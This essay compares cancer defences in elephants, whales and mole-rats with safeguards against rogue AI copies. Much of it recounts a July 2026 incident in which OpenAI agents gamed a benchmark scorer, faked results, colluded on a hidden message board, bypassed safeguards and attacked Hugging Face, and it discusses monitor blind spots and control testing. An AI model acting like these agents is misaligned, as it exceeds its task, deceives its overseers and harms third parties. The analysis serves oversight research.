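Biologists also disagree about how little cancer elephants get. Abegglen and colleagues estimated from 644 deaths in captivity that cancer kills about 4.8 percent of elephants, compared with 11 to 25 percent of people. Butler and colleagues found that Asian elephants get less malignant cancer than their size predicts, but that the rate is not exceptionally low. Compton and colleagues cite two studies in which about 41 percent of Asian elephants had a tumor. In one study 0.4 percent of the elephants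 had a malignant tumor, and in the other 14.6 percent did.

Other large mammals don't have elephants' extra copies of TP53. Matthews, Nikoonejad Fard and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Gene Copy Number in Cancer-Related Pathways Is Associated With Cancer Prevalence*, counted the copies of every protein-coding gene in 94 mammals and found no gene whose copy number rose with body size or lifespan. They left out retrogenes that no longer code for a protein, so the result has little bearing on elephants. But it suggests that large mammals in general didn't become cancer-resistant by adding copies of one particular gene.

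### DNA repair in bowhead whales

Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) discusses a 2025 study by Firsanov and colleagues that used skin and lung cells from these whales. The whale cells needed fewer cancer-causing changes than human cells to turn malignant, although the team had expected them to need more.

The whales' advantage seems to be that such changes happen less often. Whale tumors had fewer mutations than human or mouse tumors, and whale cells repaired breaks across both strands of DNA more efficiently and accurately. Whale cells also made far more of a repair protein called CIRBP. Human cells repaired breaks better when the team gave them whale CIRBP, and fruit flies engineered to make either the human or the whale version lived longer and resisted radiation better.

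In the multistage formula, a whale cell needs fewer changes to become cancerous (a smaller k), but each change happens at a much lower rate (a much smaller u). Suppose one animal has three checks on each cell, and each check fails in one cell in 1,000 over a lifetime. All three fail together in one cell in a billion. Another animal has two checks, but each fails in one cell in 100,000. Both fail together in one cell in 10 billion, so the animal with fewer checks is ten times safer per cell.

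Nobody has yet shown that CIRBP prevents cancer in a whole mammal, and Paniagua and Joyce suggest testing it in mice. The evidence for a general link between DNA repair and long life is stronger. According to *Molecular evolution of animal aging*, a comparison of 20 rodent species with maximum lifespans from 3 to over 40 years found that longer-lived species were better at repairing double-strand breaks. Repair of sunlight damage didn't correlate with lifespan but was better in species that are active by day, so selection seems to have improved each kind of repair where animals needed it.

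### Growth control in naked mole-rats

Naked mole-rats are rodents that can live about 30 years, ten times as long as mice of similar size. Their connective-tissue cells stop dividing when they touch only a few neighbors, so they never grow as densely in a dish as human or mouse cells. *A Trickster in Disguise* attributes this to hyaluronan, a long sugar molecule found between cells, which naked mole-rats make in an unusually large form. When researchers added an enzyme that breaks down hyaluronan, the cells filled the dish.

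The strongest support comes from an experiment, described in *From Churchill to Elephants*, in which mice with the naked mole-rat's version of a gene for making hyaluronan lived longer and resisted cancer better than ordinary mice.

Other evidence makes the mechanism harder to accept as a full explanation. Blind mole-rats are another long-lived burrowing rodent, and their cells produce even more of the large hyaluronan. Yet *Pronounced cancer resistance in a subterranean rodent, the blind mole-rat, Spalax* reports that these cells still grow until they fill the dish, and cites work in which hyaluronan helped cancer cells invade. A group led by Braude has questioned whether naked mole-rat hyaluronan is unusually large, arguing in part that the staining method wasn't specific. *The naked truth* rejects this because several teams had detected the molecule by more than one method, with controls.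 The mouse experiment shows that the gene can protect an animal, but it doesn't seem to show that the gene is the naked mole-rat's main protection.

The protection is also incomplete. *From humans to hydra* describes six tumor cases in zoo animals, four of them in a colony descended from a single pair. It adds that more cases may turn up as captive animals grow older.

### Selection among bodies

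These defenses presumably evolved through the selection Nunney describes, in which animals that die of cancer before they finish breeding leave fewer offspring. Abegglen and colleagues explain why this selection would have been strong in elephants. Females breed and raise young throughout a lifespan of 50 to 80 years, older males get more chances to mate, and herds with older matriarchs may do better. An elephant that died of cancer at 50 would therefore miss out on many future offspring. Calves also grow from about 100 kg to more than 3,000 kg in under ten years, which takes a great deal of cell division. Long-lived rockfish are a similar case, because they produce more eggs as they age.

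Selection of this kind is slow. If a new gene variant prevents enough cancers to give its carriers 1 percent more offspring, and it survives its first generations, it takes about 920 generations to spread from 1 percent to 99 percent of the population. That is about 23,000 years at 25 years per generation, and the elephant lineage probably needed many such variants. The hyrax, a small relative of elephants, has only one TP53 gene, and its lineage split from theirs 54 to 65 million years ago. African and Asian elephants both have extra copies of the gene, so the copying had probably begun before they separated 6.6 to 8.8 million years ago.

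Some defenses may have started as adaptations to something other than cancer. The protein CIRBP responds to cold, so whales may make so much of it because they live in icy water. The naked mole-rat's growth control seems to come from adaptations to burrowing. An AI operator may be protected by accident too, for example if a spending limit meant to control the computing bill also stops rogue copies from multiplying.

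### Evolutionary lag

If defenses take a long time to evolve, they may not match an animal's present size. Butler and colleagues found a link between cancer and past changes in body size, which suggests that defenses also depend on a species' history. Among birds and mammals of the same size, a species whose ancestors had changed size twice as much would be expected to have about 43 percent fewer malignant tumors (plausible range 14 to 64 percent). They found no such effect in amphibians and reptiles, and speculate that some of these animals need looser control of cell growth because they regrow lost limbs.

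Compton and colleagues' objection to the measure implies that a lag can go in either direction. A lineage that shrank might have more protection than it needs, and one that grew quickly might have too little.

Erten, Tollis and Kokko (2025), in *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences*, explored the first possibility in a simulation of birds' ancestors. The simulated lineage starts 240 million years ago at 221 kg, shrinks to 0.8 kg by 163 million years ago, and then stays that size. Its defense level, d, runs from 0 to 1 and slows each step toward cancer by a factor of 1 − d. Defense also reduces reproduction, so lifetime reproductive success is

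L(d) × (1 − d^(1/c))

where L(d) is the expected lifespan and c sets how costly defense is. With c at 0.8, a defense level of 0.5 reduces the rate of reproduction by about 42 percent. With c at 0.01, even a level of 0.9 costs almost nothing.

The ancestor had about 276 times as many cells as the bird. The main simulations assume that cancer takes three steps, so each step would have to be about 6.5 times slower in the ancestor to give both animals the same cancer risk at the same age. After the lineage shrank, costly defenses were mostly wasted, because small animals usually died of something else first. What happened next depended on how often mutations affecting the defenses arose:

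- With frequent mutations, the defenses weakened in step with body size.
- With very rare mutations, birds kept the dinosaur's defenses. They lived longer and died of cancer less often, but had fewer offspring than they could have had.
- In between, a few large mutations sometimes left the defenses too weak.

Flying animals are harder to kill, so they live long enough to benefit from strong defenses. A simulation by Erten and colleagues makes it plausible that birds' low cancer rates come partly from their ancestors, but it contains no measurements of real birds' defenses. The researchers also assume that mutations weaken defenses more often than they strengthen them, so a lineage that loses a defense and later needs it may have trouble regaining it.

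For an AI system, the more worrying lag is the kind Compton and colleagues describe, in which growth outpaces defense. Suppose the number of instances doubles every three months, and developing and installing safeguards suited to a given size takes a year. The system will always be 16 times larger than its safeguards were built for. If it doubled only once a year, it would be twice as large. This could cause trouble even if the safeguards were as good as an animal's, because an AI population doubling every three months grows a thousandfold in two and a half years.

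### A system with only one body

Selection can improve animals' defenses because cancer can kill one animal without harming the rest, and the survivors pass on whatever protected them. A singleton has no rivals of its own kind, so this kind of selection can't improve its defenses. Some people therefore see cancer as an argument against building one. A single giant organism might fight cancer better than any ordinary animal because it could support a better immune system and wouldn't have to spend energy on competitors. But if its defenses failed even once, whatever took it over would become the singleton.

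Much of this argument is about spares. If three independent systems each have a 10 percent chance of ruin, the chance that all three are ruined is 0.1 percent. A single system would have to be 100 times safer than each of the three to do as well.

The calculation assumes that ruin in one system doesn't spread to the others, just as cancer nearly always dies with the animal it started in. The chance that at least one of the three systems is ruined is 27 percent, so if a rogue lineage in one could take over the others, having three would be worse than having one. Three systems running the same model could also all fail for the same reason. The case for several systems therefore depends on how well they are isolated from one another and how different they are.

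A singleton could also get some of the advantages of having several bodies. It might divide its instances into ten sections that can't start copies in each other, give each section somewhat different safeguards, and replace any section that fails with a copy of a sound one. Selection would then act among the sections as it does among animals, but a failure in the one authority over them would still affect every section.

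### Testing defenses before they are needed

The main reply to the one-body argument is that a designer can find working safeguards without waiting for failures. The operator can plant rogue copies in small test populations, see which safeguards work, and install those in the main system. A species can't normally take a defense from another species, but researchers have moved elephant retrogenes into mouse cells, whale CIRBP into human cells and a naked mole-rat gene into mice, and each transfer had some of the expected effect. Copying a safeguard between AI systems should be far easier.

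Experiments on animals also show how to get results quickly. Abegglen and colleagues irradiated elephant cells instead of waiting for them to suffer damage, and an operator can likewise create faults on purpose. Better still, the operator can remove a defense, which Schiffman couldn't do.

Suppose a system has three checks, each of which misses one rogue attempt in 1,000. If the checks fail independently, one attempt in a billion gets past all three, so an operator would need about ten billion attempts to see ten get through. If the operator instead tests each check with the other two switched off, 10,000 attempts should produce about ten misses. Testing all three this way would take 30,000 attempts. The operator would also have to test the checks in pairs, because multiplying the three rates is valid only if the failures are unrelated. The tests need a sealed environment because they deliberately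 create the rogue copies that the checks are meant to stop.

Testing can also correct mistaken theories. Firsanov's team had a sensible reason to think that whale cells would need more changes to become cancerous, but the experiment showed that they needed fewer. However, a safeguard that works in one system may not work in another, as the two kinds of mole-rat suggest.

### Whether a defense holds at the next size

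Thorough tests at one size may not be enough at a larger size. By the multistage formula, if the number of instances grows by a factor G, each of the k checks must become G^(1/k) times more reliable to keep the total risk the same.

| Growth in instances | Improvement needed per check, 2 checks | 3 checks | 6 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times | 3.2 times |
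| 1 million times | 1,000 times | 100 times | 10 times |

An animal with six independent checks against cancer can grow a million times larger at the same overall risk if each check becomes ten times more reliable. This is why modest changes in cells could protect much larger animals. But improving the checks separately doesn't reduce the risk of a common cause defeating all of them, and in an AI system that risk grows in direct proportion to the number of instances.

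Size can also bring new problems. Suppose ten people review every request to start a copy, and each review takes a minute. They can handle 4,800 requests in an eight-hour day. If the system grows tenfold, requests have to wait, or the reviewers have to spend six seconds on each. A fault that occurs in one instance in 10 million would probably not appear in a test with 10,000 instances, but the full system might have several cases.

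Unlike evolution, the operator can stop growing the system until its defenses are ready. The system could grow tenfold at a time, with new tests at each stage. A trouble-free run at one stage would be weak evidence that the next will be safe, so the tests should include switching off checks.

An elephant calf inherits cancer defenses suited to an adult, because selection acted on ancestors that grew to full size. An operator could likewise install, at the start, the safeguards that the largest planned system will need. These would be excessive at first, like the dinosaur defenses that the simulated birds inherited, and would slow the system down while it was small.

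## How rogue cells and rogue agents spread and are caught

Even a well-defended body produces some cells that get past all their internal checks, and it then has to find and kill them. An AI system with good safeguards on copying would face the same task with rogue copies. Biologists argued for most of the twentieth century about whether the immune system finds and kills cancer cells. For AI, the best evidence comes from July 2026, when hundreds of agents at OpenAI broke their rules together.

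### Mice without lymphocytes

Paul Ehrlich suggested in 1909 that the immune system recognizes and removes tumor cells. According to *Role of Hypoxia in the Interferon Response*, the first experiments to test this, in the 1970s, failed because they used nude mice, which are born without a thymus but are only partly immunodeficient. These mice got no more tumors than ordinary mice, and most researchers dropped the idea. Researchers later found that nude mice still have some working T cells.

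Vijay Shankaran, Robert Schreiber and colleagues reported a cleaner test in *IFNgamma and lymphocytes prevent primary tumour development and shape tumour immunogenicity* (2001). Disabling a gene called RAG2 left their mice with no working lymphocytes, the white blood cells that include T cells. Washington University's *Four Key Findings* reports that 58 percent of these mice developed tumors after an injection of a carcinogen, compared with 19 percent of normal mice. Among mice kept for 15 months without the carcinogen, all 12 that lacked lymphocytes developed tumors, and half of them had cancer. Two of the 11 normal mice had benign tumors and none had cancer.

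Lymphocytes don't work alone. *Demonstration of an interferon γ-dependent tumor surveillance system in immunocompetent mice* (Kaplan, Shankaran and colleagues, 1998) had already traced much of the protection to interferon-gamma, a signaling protein that makes tumor cells display more of their abnormal proteins. But the protection is far from complete, since 70 percent of normal mice in *The impact of regulatory T cells on carcinogen-induced sarcogenesis* developed tumors within 200 days of a dose of the carcinogen. All the mice without interferon-gamma had tumors within 160 days, so in this experiment the protein mostly delayed cancer.

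Studies of people also support this. In 2011 Engels and colleagues reported that Americans with transplanted organs, who take immune-suppressing drugs, had about twice the usual risk of cancer. Some of the largest increases were in cancers caused by viruses, such as Kaposi's sarcoma, so part of the immune system's protection probably comes from controlling viruses rather than recognizing tumor cells. People born with severe immune defects also seem to get more of some cancers, although, according to *Does the Immune System Naturally Protect Against Cancer?*, researchers have studied too few of them to say how much more.

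### How tumors escape

A tumor is hard to detect because it is almost identical to the tissue around it. Mutations in a common adult solid tumor change the proteins made by a few dozen of its roughly 20,000 genes, and the tumor's cells display fragments of only some of the changed proteins. Healthy cells also have mutations, so a difference from the inherited genome isn't enough to identify a cancer.

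If the immune system became more sensitive, it would attack healthy tissue. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) describes how the thymus limits such attacks by exposing new T cells to a wide range of the body's own proteins and eliminating those that bind too strongly. This prevents many autoimmune diseases, but it also removes the T cells most likely to react to a tumor that makes mostly normal proteins.

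Schreiber and colleagues later divided the contest between tumor and immune system into three phases. In the first, elimination, the immune system kills abnormal cells before they form a noticeable tumor. If a few survive, equilibrium may follow, in which immune cells keep the tumor from growing but can't get rid of it. Escape begins when some tumor cells have changed enough to grow despite the immune system.

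Equilibrium can last for years. In 2007 Koebel and colleagues gave mice a low dose of the carcinogen and selected those that still had no growing tumors months later. When the team disabled these mice's immune defenses, tumors soon appeared in many of them. A case from 2003 suggests the same thing happens in people. Two patients developed melanoma from kidneys transplanted from the same donor. Doctors had treated the donor for melanoma 16 years earlier and thought the cancer was cured. The donor's immune system had probably been holding the remaining cells in check, and the immunosuppressive drugs that protected the kidneys let those cells grow.

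The 2001 experiments also suggest how tumors escape the immune system. Tumors from normal mice kept growing when the team transplanted them into other healthy mice, but the healthy mice rejected 8 of 20 tumors that had grown in mice without lymphocytes. The immune systems of the normal mice had presumably killed the most recognizable cells and left the rest to multiply. A defense that doesn't kill every abnormal cell therefore selects for those it can't detect.

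In another experiment, the team took aggressive tumors from normal mice and added TAP1, a protein that helps cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface. Healthy mice then rejected the tumors, but mice without lymphocytes didn't, which suggests that displaying the fragments helps only when lymphocytes are there to respond.

### Cancers that outlive their hosts

Most cancers die with the animal they started in, but a few spread to other animals. A tumor that passes between dogs, mostly during mating, began in a single animal several thousand years ago, and its cells are still genetically closer to that animal than to the dogs they now live in. Tasmanian devils have a facial cancer that spreads when they bite each other. Researchers first saw it in 1996, and it has since killed most of the devils in many areas. About 20 years after that first sighting, they described a second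 contagious facial cancer that had started separately in another devil.

The body should reject these cells as it would a badly matched transplant. The first devil cancer largely avoids this because its cells display few or no MHC molecules, so T cells have almost nothing to check. The dog tumor also displays few of them while growing, but a dog's immune system can often shrink it later.

A rogue lineage of AI instances that survived on other machines after its original system was gone could likewise keep any evasion methods it had acquired.

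### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. Each agent was an instance of an OpenAI model with its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

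ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a place where they could leave messages for one another. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this improvised message board. The agents also bypassed several safeguards. On July 11, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

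The agents mainly hoped to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks they couldn't do honestly. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version didn't check for this, and the agents could have passed with answers they had found within hours of setting up the board.

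Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent took part, though some may have done so only briefly. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it".

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused completely after concluding that the activity was malicious. Chassang quotes a similar refusal from OpenAI's report, which may have come from the same agent. Another agent kept attacking but decided not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to request data, and obeyed when another agent vetoed this as social engineering (tricking people into giving access). No agent told a human, though a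 search of the transcripts found between three and six that considered doing so.

Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. Certain experiments could end an agent's run or make it fail its task, so recruiter agents looked for others with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent with a very large budget hesitated, then agreed, reasoning "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing a forbidden answer, so they were giving up less than it appears. At least one agent dropped an experiment after calculating that it was too risky for its own task.

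A large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Nobody has explained why. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the runs, because the agents had shown no sign of expecting to stop. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

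Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it detected and analyzed the intrusion largely with its own AI. According to SecurityBrief UK, language models sorted the company's security data and flagged the break-in, and other agents then reconstructed events from a log of more than 17,000 actions.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, which responders traced to agents using a message board. On-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. As in the mice that had TAP1 in their tumors but no lymphocytes, the problem was visible but there was no adequate response.

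### Descent or persuasion

A cancer spreads by descent, meaning each new cancer cell comes from an older one. The attack on Hugging Face can't have spread that way, because most of the agents that joined were running before it began, and OpenAI had launched them.

This fits Chassang's reading that the agents passed on ideas instead of copies of themselves. Chassang calls these ideas memes, the biologist Richard Dawkins's word for ideas that pass from mind to mind as genes pass from parent to child. The agent that founded the board passed its notes, including the mistaken belief about the scorer, to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent accepted the belief and then handed out work to hundreds of others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received an assignment that came from the newer agent, directly or through others.

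Chassang compares this to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, sometimes across species. A plasmid for antibiotic resistance can turn up in bacteria with no recent common ancestor. The board also linked agents running on different models. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, and about 5 percent were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

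Persuasion can spread a behavior much faster than copying can. A line of copies that doubled every hour would need about nine and a half hours to grow from one agent to 700, while a message on a shared board can reach everyone at once. If 500 agents read the message and one in 100 acts on it, it adds five participants, each of whom can post more messages.

It also leaves an operator more to clean up, because an agent's messages can outlast the agent. After July 13, a later group of agents found the board again and adopted a method the first group had invented for proving who wrote a message. Chassang therefore recommends that operators trace every file a rogue agent has created or used and keep other agents away from it.

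Persuasion may be too strong a word, though. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 25 had been assigned by another agent, and 21 wanted to help the others (an agent could have several motives). The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are about right, the messages mostly gave the agents a new way to pursue something they already wanted.

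### One deviant line or a shared disposition

OpenAI accidentally ran something close to an experiment on this. In early July it paused some evaluations to fix a security weakness, and on July 6 it replaced the system that held the agents' earlier messages, which erased those messages. New runs began on July 7. By the next evening, agents had set up two new boards about five hours apart. The second became the main one, and the agent that founded it didn't know about the first.

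The habit returned within two days of the messages being erased, which suggests that the agents were disposed to look for one another whenever they got stuck. The board's customs also had more than one origin. Two agents thought of giving each agent its own mailbox, the second apparently without having heard of the first.

The disposition may have come from training. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI traced the breach to tests of an unreleased model on May 7. Wijk and colleagues add that agents had been using unauthorized boards in training since May. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the models had learned to collaborate in some settings, which could have made them treat requests from other agents as instructions. If training rewarded runs that had benefited from the boards, every later copy of the weights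 would have inherited a tendency to use them. This would be a kind of descent, but from the weights all the instances shared rather than from one rogue instance. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, so this explanation is unproven.

The agents' situation also mattered. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the main board. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. The investigators studied agents that used the board, so we can't tell from their figures how many others would have joined if they had found it.

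Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by showing the board's messages to new instances one at a time and counting how many join the attack. Repeating the test with an unrelated model would show how much depends on the weights. Outsiders can't run the test on the main model because OpenAI deactivated it after the incident.

Both explanations are probably right. The attack began with a few agents and spread through messages, but it spread so widely because the agents reading them were nearly identical. An argument that convinces one instance is likely to convince most of the others. A cell that breaks the body's rules has neighbors that still follow them, but in this attack most of the neighboring agents joined in.

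### Is a shared flaw the larger danger?

This suggests that shared flaws may be a greater concern than rogue lineages, because identical copies have identical weaknesses. A rogue lineage that doubled every day would need 20 days to grow from one instance to a million, and monitors could catch it at any point. A flaw that a million instances already share has no growth phase, so they can all fail on the same day if they all meet the situation that triggers it.

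In 1970 most of the corn in the United States carried the same inherited trait. Seed companies had bred it in for convenience, but it happened to make the plants vulnerable to one strain of fungus. The resulting blight destroyed about 15 percent of the national crop, though no individual plant had developed a fault of its own.

A shared flaw can also disable the monitors, and extra checks of the same kind do little to prevent this common-cause failure. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although instances of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and one of its summaries played down plainly malicious conduct. They saw no sign that it was lying, but say they might not have noticed.

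Reis and La Cava argue for diverse checks, partly because immune systems use many kinds of cells and receptors. They want developers to detect bad behavior with methods unrelated to those used to train good behavior, since a test with the same blind spots as the training method will tend to pass whatever the training produces. For example, a developer who trains a model on people's ratings of its answers could check it by examining the activity inside the network. Reis and La Cava propose principles but report no experiments, and they concede that methods for looking inside networks are hard to interpret and mostly find only what researchers already know to look for.

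The main reply to the shared-flaw view is that a shared flaw is easier to find and fix than a rogue lineage, because testing one instance gives evidence about all of them. If every instance misbehaves in 1 percent of situations, 300 varied tests have a 95 percent chance of exposing the flaw. But if one instance in a million belongs to a rogue lineage, inspecting 300 instances at random has only a 0.03 percent chance of finding it. Correcting the weights would also fix every new copy, while a rogue lineage might already be running somewhere else.

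That reply works best for flaws that show up often. If the trigger is a one-in-a-million situation, 300 tests will almost certainly miss it, yet a large system may run into it every day. An operator also has to act on what the tests find. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized boards for two months before the attack, and its monitoring had raised an alert. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

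For now, the evidence favors the shared-flaw view. Hundreds of near-identical agents have misbehaved together, while the reports on this incident don't describe any line of agents that copied itself. But this incident was able to end once the agents' runs stopped and Hugging Face cut off their access. A lineage with its own copies of the weights on other people's machines would be far harder to stop, as the devils' cancer is, so it could do more harm even if it is a rarer kind of failure.

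The two could also combine. If every instance shared a flaw, a single deviant instance could write a message that triggers it in all of them.

### Checking weights and watching conduct

Operators can check an instance more thoroughly than the immune system can check a cell. An operator can run a fingerprint check on all of an instance's weights without harming the instance. Sequencing a cell's whole genome normally destroys the cell, so T cells have to judge cells by the protein fragments on their surface.

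Every agent that attacked Hugging Face would probably have passed this check, because OpenAI had launched them all from its own models. The problem was how the agents behaved when they faced an impossible task and a board full of messages, so the operator still has to watch what the instances do.

Watching agents is expensive. Many of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript, and still had to leave many of the AI's findings unchecked. Simple automatic alarms would cost much less. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the guardrails on its public products would have recognized the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues didn't test that claim, which was outside their scope. The models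 were running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The company also plans to monitor its agents' written reasoning more closely. In July the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and getting past automated checks, and only rarely about hiding from people. However, about 7 percent of the transcripts contained results that agents had faked. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators might have missed better fakes.

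The reasoning may become less revealing. If a developer trains new models on the runs that its monitors didn't flag, it will favor models that avoid attention, much as the tumors that survived in mice with healthy immune systems were the hardest to recognize. OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, which removes one source of this pressure. Chassang makes the related point that antibiotic doses too weak to kill bacteria select for resistant ones. Similarly, agents that repeatedly meet weak safeguards can learn to get around them and pass on what they learned in files.

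Chassang also suggests training agents to recognize misconduct in others and report it to humans, since a central monitor can't follow every exchange in a large population. A few of the July agents thought about raising the alarm but decided that it wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it, and some took their concerns to the message board instead. In the body, T cells inspect cells directly, so the body doesn't depend on a cell's neighbors to report it. An operator who wants instances to report one another would have to give them somewhere to report to and test whether they use it when most of the others have joined in the misconduct.
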